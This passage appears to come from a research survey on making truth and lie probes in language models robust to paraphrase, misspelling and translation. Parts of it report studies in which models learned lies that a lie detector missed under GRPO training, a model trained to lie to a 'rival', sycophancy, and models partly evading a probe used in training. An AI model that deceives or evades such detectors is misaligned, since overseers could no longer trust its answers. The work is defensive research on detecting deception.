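| AttCT | attention patterns | 2% | 9% | 84% |

The three internal methods almost eliminated the kind of sycophancy they were trained on but transferred poorly to the separate test. BCT's average of 78% on that test is misleading because nearly all of the improvement came from Gemma 3 27B, whose rate fell from 92% to 46%.

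BCT's weak result in the middle columns conflicts with the earlier study by Irpan and colleagues, in which BCT raised Gemma 3 4B's avoidance rate by 12 points. Gautam and colleagues found that BCT had practically no effect on MMLU questions with the same model. Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method and trained the attention weights directly, while Gautam and colleagues trained only small LoRA additions. BCT may have needed different settings, so the table is weak evidence that matching internal states is better in general.

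There is stronger evidence that the three internal methods resemble one another. In Gemma 3 4B, training with any one of them reduced the losses of the other two, while training with BCT did not. Gautam and colleagues also averaged the shifts that each method caused in the model's internal values on the same prompts. At layer 13, the internal methods' shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.79 with one another and close to zero with BCT's.

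They also copied a single layer-26 hidden state from the ACT-trained model into the original one. With this change, the original model correctly answered 78% of the questions on which only the trained model had resisted the suggestion. The changed hidden states therefore account for much of the changed behaviour, at least for this kind of cue.

### Paraphrases share few tokens

ACT works on cues because the question itself stays the same. Paraphrases usually leave much less to match. For example, the endings of "The city of Paris is in France." and "In France, the city of Paris is." have only the full stop in common.

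Matching hidden states at the word "France" instead works poorly when the rewording changes the word order. In the original sentence, "France" comes after "Paris", so its hidden state can reflect whether the claim is true. In the reworded sentence, "France" comes before the city, so its hidden state is the same whether the city is Paris or Toronto and can't match both a true target and a false one. The squared loss is smallest when that hidden state equals the average of the two targets, which doesn't distinguish true from false.

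Gautam and colleagues ran into two related failures, one of them with prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. The shared prompt comes before those words, so its hidden states are the same with and without the attack, and the loss for matching them is zero from the start. The tokens whose hidden states are matched must therefore come after the words that differ.

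The other failure involved conversations in which a user rejects the model's answer 20 times. The clean prompt contained only the original question, so most of the tokens to be matched had no counterpart in it. On one set of prompts, before this training, Gemma 3 27B used highly distressed language in 62% of its replies by the final turn. The three internal methods raised this to 85–90%, while BCT reduced it to zero. Gautam and colleagues partly blame the missing counterparts, which left the loss without a clear target.

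The simplest solution for paraphrases is to match only the last token, whose hidden state can include information from the whole sentence. Ending every prompt with the same phrase, such as a request to judge the statement, would probably work better. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens found that a fixed ending helped probes transfer between conversations of different lengths. It would also give ACT several identical tokens to match after the whole statement.

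The choice of layer matters more for paraphrases than for cues. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures how similarly pairs of models represent a set of sentences. Similarity was 0.47 when both models read the same sentences, 0.44 when one read paraphrases, and 0.22 when one read the words in scrambled order. In the first layer, however, scrambled sentences matched the originals better than paraphrases did. Early layers seem to reflect mainly which words are present, so matching paraphrases there would push the model to discard the words before it had computed their meaning. This suggests matching later layers. MLPCT worked best when applied to all layers, but the tokens it matched were the same words in both prompts.

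Another option is to average the hidden states over all tokens and match the averages, which works for sentences of any length. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) did this at the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large. They trained on 2,900 pairs of original and altered texts, using cosine distance. They measured what share of its accuracy each model lost when its task instructions contained altered words or spellings.

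Matching hidden states reduced the accuracy loss by 33.8% on average. With replaced words, the loss fell from 17.4% to 11.3%, and with misspellings from 7.7% to 5.3%. Asking the model to repair the instruction first reduced the loss more on average, by 41.7% without training and 59.2% with training and repeated repairs. Agrawal and colleagues measured only classification accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether truth became easier to read from the hidden states.

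Averaging over tokens can also obscure the difference between a true statement and a false one. If only the last of ten tokens distinguishes them, averaging shrinks that difference to a tenth of its size and its contribution to a squared loss to a hundredth, so the loss would mostly reward matching everything else.

### Two examples in two dimensions

Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate for truth and one for style. Rewording moves every statement by 2 along the style coordinate and also weakens the truth signal. The table shows two cases: training removes only the style shift, or it makes the hidden states of the original and reworded statements match perfectly.

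| | Original | Reworded, before training | Style shift removed | Perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statement | (1, 0) | (0.4, 2) | (0.4, 0) | (1, 0) |
| False statement | (−1, 0) | (−0.4, 2) | (−0.4, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Matching loss | – | 4.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Gap between true and false | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 |

Matching hidden states perfectly across wordings removes the wording difference and restores the truth signal. But removing the style shift alone cuts the loss by 92% without changing the gap between true and false statements. If the scatter within each group also stays the same, a retrained probe would do no better than before.

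Something similar could easily happen in a real model. Nearly all of the drift that Shi and colleagues measured was common to all facts, so training could remove this shared drift without making true and false statements any easier to separate. Training may also gain little along the truth direction when the changes in wording are very mild. Cho and colleagues found that, in the few dimensions that best separate correct from incorrect answers in Qwen2-7B, the variance between the two was 17 times the variance caused by adding openings such as "Simply put".

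In the second example, matching does damage. The first coordinate again represents truth, but the second now represents how closely the city and country are associated, as in the earlier example based on Bürger and colleagues' two truth directions. "Paris is in France" is at (1, 2) and "Paris is in Japan" is at (−1, −2). Rewording shrinks only the truth coordinate, moving the two statements to (0.4, 2) and (−0.4, −2).

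Training on these pairs could teach the model a simple rule, which is to ignore the first coordinate and replace it with half of the second:

(x, y) → (y/2, y)

This sends both reworded statements exactly to their targets and leaves the originals where they were, so the loss is zero. The problem appears only with negated statements, which were not in the training data.

| Statement | Truth | Before training | After training |
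|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (−1, −2) | (−1, −2) |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) |

"Paris is not in France" now has the same hidden state as "Paris is in France". Even a retrained probe would have an AUROC of 0.5 on these four statements, although a test on the affirmative ones alone would give a perfect score. All the training pairs were genuine paraphrases and the reference was frozen, so neither precaution prevents this kind of damage. Adding negated statements to the training data, each with its own reference, would help because the rule above would then have a loss of 4 on each of them.

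Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much and that their tests for this were not exhaustive. Gautam and colleagues found a possible case of this problem. They put up to 32 harmless biographical facts about a famous person in a prompt, which usually made a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model answer as that person. They then trained the model to ignore such facts, using only facts about Hitler.

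After MLPCT, the model no longer adopted any of the 44 tested identities. But its average score on two moral questions fell from 90 to 60 out of 100 when the facts described a benign figure such as Marie Curie or Gandhi. After BCT, the model also no longer adopted any identity, and it scored 100 on the same questions.

With the MLPCT model, every benign figure scored exactly 60 and every harmful one exactly 100. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the model had lost the ability to engage constructively with biographical context. They may be right, but the scores are odd, since a model that had stopped using the biographies would score the same for both groups. The result is evidence of a harmful side effect, but it doesn't clearly show that the model had lost the ability to tell the two groups apart.

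### Contrastive training

Contrastive training addresses the risk of lost distinctions by pulling the hidden states of paraphrases together and pushing those of texts with different meanings apart. *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (Yan, Wang et al., 2024) applied it to task instructions. It pulled each example toward a version with a paraphrased instruction and the same input and answer, and pushed it away from examples with the same instruction but a different input and answer. Pushing away examples from entirely different tasks was less useful, because the model already represented them very differently.

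If s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the hidden states of two paraphrases, and each s⁻ is the similarity to a text with a different meaning, the loss is

L = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

The constant τ controls how strongly the loss responds to small differences, and Yan and colleagues set it to 0.05.

This loss would have detected the damage in the second example above. Suppose the text to push away from "Paris is in France" is "Paris is not in France", and the paraphrases already match perfectly, so s⁺ is 1. Before training, the statement and its negation have a cosine similarity s⁻ of 0.6, which gives a loss of about 0.0003. After the rule merges them, s⁻ is also 1 and the loss rises to 0.69.

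Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on 52,000 examples from 25 datasets. They also trained a copy on the same data with only the next-token loss, to isolate the effect of the contrastive loss. The table shows the average accuracy on ten language-understanding datasets, with instructions that neither model had seen.

| Change to the instruction | Ordinary loss | With contrastive loss | Gain (points) |
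|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 71.1% | 1.9 |
| Misspelled words | 65.6% | 69.4% | 3.8 |
| Replaced words | 63.1% | 67.5% | 4.4 |
| Random characters added at the end | 65.8% | 68.8% | 3.0 |
| Paraphrase | 67.9% | 69.4% | 1.5 |

The gains are modest but consistent. Training used only paraphrases, but the gains extend to typos and random characters and are smallest on new paraphrases. Accuracy rose most on judging grammar (6.3 points) and recognising paraphrases (5.4 points), and by less than 2 points on sentiment and on inference between sentences. None of these tasks directly tests whether a model can recognise a true factual statement.

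Yan and colleagues also compared matching the last token's hidden state with matching an average over tokens, and the last token worked better. But their text included the correct answer, so the matched hidden state came after the model had read it. The texts that training pushed apart had different answers, so the model could partly tell them apart by the answer alone. A truth probe usually takes the hidden state from a statement before any answer appears, and this training may have less effect there.

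One could apply the method to truth by training the model to pull a statement's hidden states toward those of its paraphrases and push them away from those of its negation. This would require no truth labels, because a statement and its negation always differ in truth. But the model could separate the two just by representing whether the word "not" is present. The loss would then be low even if no single direction separated true statements from false ones.

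A more recent approach trains partly without written paraphrases. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) alternates between two steps. The first learns a small change to the model's internal representation of a prompt that acts like a difficult paraphrase, under a constraint meant to preserve the meaning. The second trains the model to respond well despite that change. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this improved the quality of responses to the least favourable wording by 0.5 to 4 percentage points. The gain was again measured in responses rather than in internal truth representations, and the learned changes may not correspond to any real sentence.

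### Separability before and after training

These studies measured refusals, task accuracy, response quality or resistance to suggestions. None retrained a truth probe on reworded statements before and after matching hidden states. Yan and colleagues plotted the hidden states of differently worded instructions and found that contrastive training brought them closer together, but the plot doesn't show whether true and false statements stayed apart.

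Gautam and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would comply with a harmful request or refuse it. They trained these probes on models that had not gone through consistency training.

Hejabi and colleagues' analysis of Flip-Flop Consistency comes closest to a before-and-after test, though the method trains outputs rather than hidden states. After training, the classes in RTE and three other datasets of the same type were tighter and at least as far apart as before. But these classes describe how two sentences are related, not whether a statement is true.

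A direct test would combine ACT with Haller and colleagues' method for measuring separability. Researchers would train one copy of a model to match hidden states across paraphrases, and another copy on the same paraphrases with only the ordinary loss. They would then retrain a probe at every layer of both copies, using kinds of rewording that neither copy had seen. The test set would need to include negated statements, because a probe could still score perfectly on affirmative statements even if the model had merged their hidden states with those of their negations.

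## Training on truth labels and probe scores

A model trained to match hidden states without labels can learn to represent a true statement and a false one the same way and still have a low loss. Training on truth labels or on a probe's score directly targets the difference between true and false statements. Developers already do something similar in post-training, which turns a base model trained only to predict text into an assistant and is partly meant to make its answers more truthful.

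### What ordinary post-training changes

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, checked whether post-training changes the truth direction. They compared base models with their "instruct" versions, and with one Llama model that had gone only through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations. They built a difference-of-means probe from five sets of simple statements and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each set had been the test set once. The table shows the average of the six accuracies.

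| Model tested | Its own probe | The base model's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 89.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 90.6% | 91.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 86.3% | – |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 87.2% | 89.0% |

The base model's probe worked at least as well on the post-trained models as their own probes did. Du and colleagues also added the base probe's direction to the instruct Llama's hidden states to reverse its "TRUE" or "FALSE" answers. The average effect was 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the instruct model's own direction, where 0 means no effect and 1 means complete confidence in the opposite answer.

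Some directions are less stable. In one test, adding the instruct Llama's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request, but adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%.

A direction that persists through post-training may still fail when statements are reworded, and Du and colleagues did not test this. Their probes used clean, mostly affirmative statements and layer 12 of Llama, where Poulis and colleagues found the polarity-sensitive direction about as strong as the general one. Post-training may therefore have preserved a mixture of truth and association. It also did little to sharpen the distinction, since most of the instruct Llama's gain over the base model came from the city statements dataset, where accuracy rose from 81% to 95%.

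A probe can still read the truth from a model that has been rewarded for false answers. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an "ally" and falsely to a "rival", and the trained model gave the rival a false answer every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, because it had learned to track the required answer, which always matches the true bit with allies. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. However, the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have been reading a retained copy of it.

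More targeted labels can help. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on correct and incorrect answers made unchanged probes more accurate on new tasks, but they did not reword the test questions.

### Fine-tuning on incorrect answers

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, by Vahideh Zolfaghari, reports a much larger rise in separability. She fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible but incorrect answers. She then trained probes to tell the two copies' hidden states apart.

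To test the effect of rewording, she paraphrased 106 held-out questions at each of three levels: replacing words, restructuring the sentence, and translating it into another language and back. The table gives the AUROC at each model's best layer. The figures for Gemma-2-2B are averages over three training runs.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After | On MMLU | Words replaced | Restructured | Back-translated |
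|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.805 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.587 | 0.593 | 0.579 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.819 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.552 | 0.554 | 0.548 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.838 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.529 | 0.530 | 0.524 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.730 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.560 | 0.561 | 0.559 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.913 | 0.553 | 0.562 | 0.544 |

The probes transferred almost perfectly to MMLU in four of the five models, even though its exam questions on subjects such as chemistry and world history are worded very differently from TruthfulQA's. This is hard to reconcile with Zolfaghari's conclusion that the direction depends heavily on how the training questions are phrased.

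The first two columns also measure different things. Before fine-tuning, all the hidden states come from one model, so a probe can succeed only if correct and incorrect answers produce different hidden states. After fine-tuning, the two groups of hidden states also come from different models, so a probe can succeed by detecting which model produced each hidden state.

Zolfaghari tested for this by fine-tuning two further copies of each model on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also reports traces of this general kind. Another warning sign is that the main probe for Llama reached 1.000 at layer 1, which is very early for a model to have computed whether an answer to a trick question is true.

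She thinks the trace of fine-tuning is largely separate from the honesty signal, because the two directions had an average cosine similarity below 0.05. But the trace that separates the two control copies may differ from the one that separates the honest copy from the dishonest one, so a low cosine similarity doesn't rule out the problem. A better check would be to give the same copy both correct and incorrect answers. A probe that only distinguishes between copies would then score about 0.5.

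A trace of fine-tuning easily explains the transfer to MMLU, because the same two copies processed both datasets. It doesn't by itself explain the failure on paraphrases, where the trace should still be present. The most likely additional cause is in the paper's limitations. Zolfaghari lost her original computing environment, and the copies in the paraphrase test may have been fine-tuned with different settings. If the probe was trained on hidden states from the old copies and tested on hidden states from new ones, the trace it was trained to detect would no longer have been there.

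The scores fit this explanation. Replacing a few words lowered them as much as translating the whole question into another language and back, whereas a probe that depended on phrasing should lose more as the phrasing changes more. Zolfaghari compares the paraphrase scores with those from the main experiment, so it is unclear how the later copies would have scored on the original questions. The drop to between 0.52 and 0.59 is therefore poor evidence about rewording, and the rise to 1.000 is equally poor evidence about truth.

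Other work also suggests that much of what fine-tuning changes has little to do with truth. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports that training mid-sized models on their own reasoning usually had nearly identical effects on later behaviour whether the reasoning was true or plausible but false.

### Putting a probe score into a loss or reward

A more direct approach is to make the probe's output part of the training objective. An early version, Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used a reward model, which is a language model trained to predict which responses people prefer. They trained a probe on the reward model's hidden states to give each response a sycophancy score S, and subtracted that score from the ordinary reward R:

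new reward = R − λS

They set λ so that the penalty typically varied about three quarters as much as the reward. Another model then commented on 300 poems under three prompts: one stated that the user liked the poem, another that the user disliked it, and the third gave no opinion. The model wrote up to 32 comments for each prompt, and they selected the one with the highest reward.

Choosing from more comments made the selected comments more sycophantic with the ordinary reward but less sycophantic with the new one. This procedure only selects among responses, so it did not change any model's hidden states.

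Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, put a probe into the loss itself:

L = L_LM + λ · p(h)

L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss, and p(h) is the probability of toxicity that a frozen probe assigns to the hidden state h. For truth, one would replace p(h) with the probe's error on a labelled statement. If y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and p is now the probability of truth, the added term is

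−λ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

With the logistic probe from the first section, the gradient of this term with respect to h is λ(p − y)w. Training therefore pushes the hidden states of true statements along the truth direction w and those of false statements the opposite way. This push is the same whether the model retrieves the fact more reliably or recognises the training sentence and adds a multiple of w. The second solution would not move the hidden state of a misspelled version that the model doesn't recognise.

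*Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique* describes a loss of this type meant to make lies easier to detect. It combines the probe's own loss with a KL term that limits other changes to the model.

### Whether the model or only the score improves

The usual objection to training a model against a probe is that this may change what the probe detects without making the model more truthful. Wehner and Fritz checked for this using the probes from training, probes held out from it, and new probes trained afterwards. They used Gemma-3-1B. Before training, 22% to 23% of its replies to toxic comments were toxic.

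They tried using the probe in two ways. One was to apply the penalty above while the model trained on toxic comments. The other was to choose the preferred and rejected responses for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another. No gradient passed through the probe during DPO.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
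|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| DPO, text classifier chooses | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe chooses | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes choose | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

With the penalty, the training probe got slightly worse while retrained probes did not, which is consistent with the model partly evading the training probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO preserves the signal because the model must keep distinguishing the responses that the probe ranks differently. They ran each condition once and describe the results as noisy. The penalty's apparent benefit is three replies out of 100. Toxicity is also much easier to see in a text than falsehood.

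Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested the objection on lies, which they defined as responses that contradict information in the prompt. They simulated raters who prefer a lie unless a detector exposes it. An undetected lie was worth 2, a true response 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share r of lies, the average lie is worth

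2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r

At r = 0.7 this is −0.1, so lying at random would be a bad strategy. Yet with GRPO, which lets the model try many of its own responses, more than 85% of responses were deceptive when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. The model had learned the kinds of lie that the detector missed. DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of responses, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. GRPO also produced honest models when the detector was more sensitive or the penalty for departing from the original model was stronger.

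This test was deliberately hard because the reward favoured undetected lies. Training on accurate truth labels would not create that incentive, but using a probe in place of the labels brings back some of it wherever the probe is wrong. Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, along with separate held-out monitoring.

Another reply is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) did this to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B. One set of probes marked doubtful claims in the model's long answers. The model then kept, retracted or corrected each claim, and a second set of probes graded the result. During training, the grading probes read the hidden states of the frozen original as it processed the text, so the model in training could not raise its reward by altering its hidden states.

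The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer errors initially. Another 35 came from the rest of the answer becoming more accurate when corrections were inserted as the model wrote, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the probes' training labels and also judged the final answers, so any systematic errors it made would affect both the labels and the evaluation.

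After training, Prasad and colleagues used the grading probes to pick the best of 32 corrections. The probes worked as well on the trained model's hidden states as on the frozen copy's, so training had evidently not disrupted the signal. But a reward computed from a frozen copy's hidden states does not directly train the model to represent truth more clearly. This design is therefore safer for improving answers but less suited to improving the representation.

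Retraining the probe after the model has been trained is the simplest way to check whether the information is still there, but it can't show that the model uses it. In Jayabahu's experiment, the retrained probe was perfect on the Gemma model that lied to rivals, but pushing the hidden states along that probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 false answers truthful.

### Separability on the training wording

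Training on truth labels can also make true and false statements easier to separate in the training wording without improving separation in other wordings. Suppose a probe's scores for true and false statements average 1 and −1 in the original wording, and 0.4 and −0.4 after rewording, and that the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The AUROC is then 0.998 for the original wording and 0.87 for the reworded statements. If training triples the distance between true and false statements only for sentences worded like the training data, the AUROC for the original wording rises to 1.000, while the AUROC for the reworded statements stays at 0.87.

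Improving the second figure would require adding reworded versions to the labelled training statements and testing on kinds of rewording not used in training. None of the experiments above combined truth labels with such a test and a retrained probe. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned model would be a convenient starting point, since fine-tuning on labels already improved its truth signal on new tasks.

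## Methods for misspelled and translated text

A paraphrase mostly rearranges or replaces familiar words. A typo changes the letters within a word, but most models do not read letters. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and gives the model only an identification number for each one, so a misspelled word can reach the model as different numbers. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) point out in *StochasTok* that "book" is 3092 and "cook" is 171691 in GPT-4o's vocabulary, so nothing in the input shows that the two words share three letters. Translation changes the input more, replacing nearly every token.

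Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) explain tokenisation in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* with a toy vocabulary of every letter and four longer pieces: "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The table shows how this vocabulary splits "revolution" and two misspellings of it.

| Text | Tokens | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| revolution | revolution | 1 |
| revilution | re, v, i, l, ution | 5 |
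| revoltuion | re, v, ol, t, u, i, o, n | 8 |

Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of entries or more, so a misspelled word tends to split into longer fragments, but its original token still disappears. *TokSuite* (2025) compares tokenisers and reports that those keeping whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how many tokens change when text is corrupted, using five families of tokeniser. One wrong character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. They also trained four small models in the same way to represent the meaning of sentences. With 10% of characters replaced, the model that reads characters kept 70% of its score on judging how similar two sentences are, while the three that read tokens kept 49% to 55%. With 10% of words removed, all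 four kept 85% to 90%. Tokenisation therefore seems to cause much of the damage from typos.

Using larger models may not solve the problem. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found that larger models keep more of their accuracy than small ones but still lose some. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), which covers 18 open models, found noticeable performance drops in both the smallest and largest models, and some signs that instruction tuning makes models more vulnerable to typos.

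### Varying the token boundaries

One remedy is to train the model on many ways of splitting the same word. Most tokenisers use byte pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces in a fixed order of priority, so the same word always produces the same tokens. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) randomly skips some merges during training, usually with a probability of 10%. The model might then see "unrelated" as "un", "rel", "ated" or as "un", "relat", "ed".

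Training with dropout was tested on translation models using BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. Altering one character in about 10% of the source words cut the ordinary German-to-English model's score from 32.7 to 29.7, and the dropout-trained model's score from 34.2 to 32.0. Across four such tests, dropout made the drop in score from misspelling 28% to 44% smaller, although the models had never trained on misspelled text.

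StochasTok is a simpler version for language models. It tokenises the text normally, then splits randomly chosen tokens into two smaller tokens from the same vocabulary. Because the vocabulary stays the same, developers can apply it to an already pretrained model. Sims and colleagues found that it helped models with tasks such as counting letters, but they left robustness to spelling mistakes for future work.

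Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on word games, and it reached 94.0% accuracy. When they split the correctly spelled test questions into tokens at random, accuracy fell by 29.8 percentage points, compared with only 0.5 points after fine-tuning with StochasTok. A larger Llama model also did better on the word games, without training, when only the ten solved examples in its prompt were randomly split, but its accuracy on six general benchmarks changed by between −0.5 and +3.9 points.

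There is less evidence on actual typos. Steger and colleagues pretrained a model with only 50 million parameters and tested it on *TokSuite*'s questions. StochasTok raised accuracy on questions with keyboard errors from 29.3% to 41.5%, but lowered it on questions with contractions from 58.5% to 41.5%, and overall accuracy fell from 37.5% to 36.2%. The keyboard-error and contraction percentages are consistent with sets of 41 questions, in which case the gain on keyboard errors would be only five more correct answers. Perplexity on ordinary text also rose from 29.8 to 53.1, partly because the model gives some probability to unusual token splits.

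Steger and colleagues compared the hidden states for normal and random splits of the 1,000 most common English words. Fine-tuning with random splits brought these hidden states closer together, especially in later layers, while ordinary fine-tuning did not. Learning to recognise a word from its pieces should help the model with typos. But the pieces in training always spell the word correctly, so the model gets no direct practice at recognising a word with a wrong letter, such as "revilution" for "revolution".

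### Training on misspelled text

Training language models on text with typos can make their predictions less sensitive to misspellings. Tao and colleagues continued training the upper layers of several models on noisy text, then measured how much replacing 10% of characters changed the models' next-token probabilities. The training reduced the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between predictions on the original and altered text from 0.30 to 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 0.69.

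Training on text with missing words produced the same reduction, to 0.17, even though the text contained no misspellings. The two experiments used different sets of models, so the match may be a coincidence. But it raises the possibility that some of the benefit comes from further training in general. The comparison can't rule this out because the baseline models had no further training.

They also fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on instructions with and without character noise, then tested them on classifying news articles by topic and film reviews by sentiment. Each cell shows accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, then after fine-tuning with noise.

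| Model and task | Clean text | 10% of characters replaced | 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, news topic | 67% → 68% | 67% → 69% | 46% → 59% |
| 1.5B, sentiment | 90% → 87% | 79% → 77% | 57% → 62% |
| 7B, news topic | 76% → 72% | 76% → 73% | 61% → 66% |
| 7B, sentiment | 91% → 91% | 83% → 88% | 55% → 74% |

The large gains appear only at 30% noise, where about five in six five-letter words contain an error. At 10%, a higher error rate than in most human typing, accuracy rose in two cases and fell in two. Accuracy on clean text fell by 3 and 4 points in two of the four cases, though Tao and colleagues describe it as essentially unchanged. So noisy training makes the models' outputs steadier, but its benefit at realistic error rates is unclear.

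Correcting the text before giving it to the model is an alternative that takes fewer resources. Tao and colleagues recommend spell-checking mainly for search systems, and expect language models to gain less from it. In factual statements, a spell-checker may change the claim by replacing a rare name with a more common one.

### Models that read bytes

A model can also work from bytes instead of fixed tokens. Computers store text as bytes, with one byte for each unaccented English letter, so a typo usually changes one or two bytes and leaves the rest of the word intact. Processing every byte separately takes a lot of computation because it makes the input several times longer. *Byte Latent Transformer* (BLT, 2024) therefore groups bytes into patches, starting a new patch where a small model's prediction of the next byte is uncertain. A small encoder turns each patch into a vector, a large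 network processes these vectors, and a decoder turns the result back into bytes.

The main robustness test used HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most natural continuation of a text. The noisy versions have deleted or repeated characters, changed capitalisation, or spaces between capital letters. All three models in the table have 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Training tokens | Original text | Noisy text, average | 10% of characters deleted |
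|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, reads tokens | 1 trillion | 79.1% | 56.9% | 53.8% |
| BLT, reads bytes | 1 trillion | 80.6% | 64.3% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1, reads tokens | 16 trillion | 80.7% | 64.3% | 57.3% |

BLT, which reads bytes, was 7.4 points more accurate on noisy text than a token model trained on the same data. Its lead was only 4.4 points when characters were deleted, the change most like ordinary typos, and it was already 1.5 points ahead on clean text. Llama 3.1, a token model trained on sixteen times as much data, matched BLT's average on noisy text. The extra data did not help with spelling itself, since Llama 3.1 scored 20.0% on a test of manipulating letters and words, while BLT scored 54.1%.

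A successor called H-Net learns where to divide the bytes as part of its main training. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) reports that every byte-level model in its comparison was more robust on noisy HellaSwag than the token model. H-Net with two levels of grouping was the most robust. All the models had trained on clean text.

Developers can also convert an existing model to BLT instead of training one from scratch. A BLT whose large network started from Llama 3.1's weights scored 63.7% on MMLU after training on 220 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 scored 66.3%, and a BLT trained from scratch on the same amount scored 25.2%. The converted model was further behind Llama 3.1 on easy science questions, scoring 66.6% compared with 83.4%. All of these scores are for clean text.

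Conversion might preserve the truth representation too. In *Bolmo* (2025), the new byte-reading layers first learn to reproduce the original model's token vectors, and *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) uses a similar alignment stage. If this works perfectly, the rest of the network initially receives the same input as before, and true and false statements stay equally separable. Any improvement in separating misspelled statements depends on the new layers giving "revilution" nearly the same vector as "revolution".

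### Consistency of facts across languages

Methods for handling misspellings do little for translation, because a translated word can be spelled very differently from the original, as "Allemagne" is from "Germany". Reading bytes instead of tokens helps with some languages, probably those that the tokeniser handles badly. When translating into English, BLT, which reads bytes, scored 12.7 BLEU on Bengali, while the matched Llama 3 model scored 4.7. The two were nearly equal on German (42.0 and 41.3) and Italian (33.9 and 34.0).

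Researchers usually measure cross-lingual consistency by asking for the same fact in two languages and comparing the answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in English and French, getting 60 right in both languages, 25 only in English, 5 only in French and 10 in neither. One possible score is the overlap, which is the number right in both languages divided by the number right in at least one:

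overlap = 60 / (60 + 25 + 5) = 67%

Accuracy limits this score. The model gets 85 facts right in English and 65 in French, so even if all 65 were among the 85, the overlap could not exceed 65/85, or 76%. A low overlap can therefore mean that the model has learned less in French, or that it fails to use the same knowledge in both languages. Comparing answers whether or not they are right avoids this limit, but counts a shared mistake as a success.

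In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) used statements that express the same fact while mixing two languages. Consistency varied with language family and script, and they found a bottleneck at a particular layer. The most promising remedies were training on text that switches between languages and using a training objective that aligns words with their translations. Copying hidden states from one run into another at test time also looked promising.

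Word alignment should help the model retrieve the same facts from "Germany" and "Allemagne". But like matching hidden states across paraphrases, it does not directly train the model to separate true statements from false ones.

### Missing facts and facts represented differently

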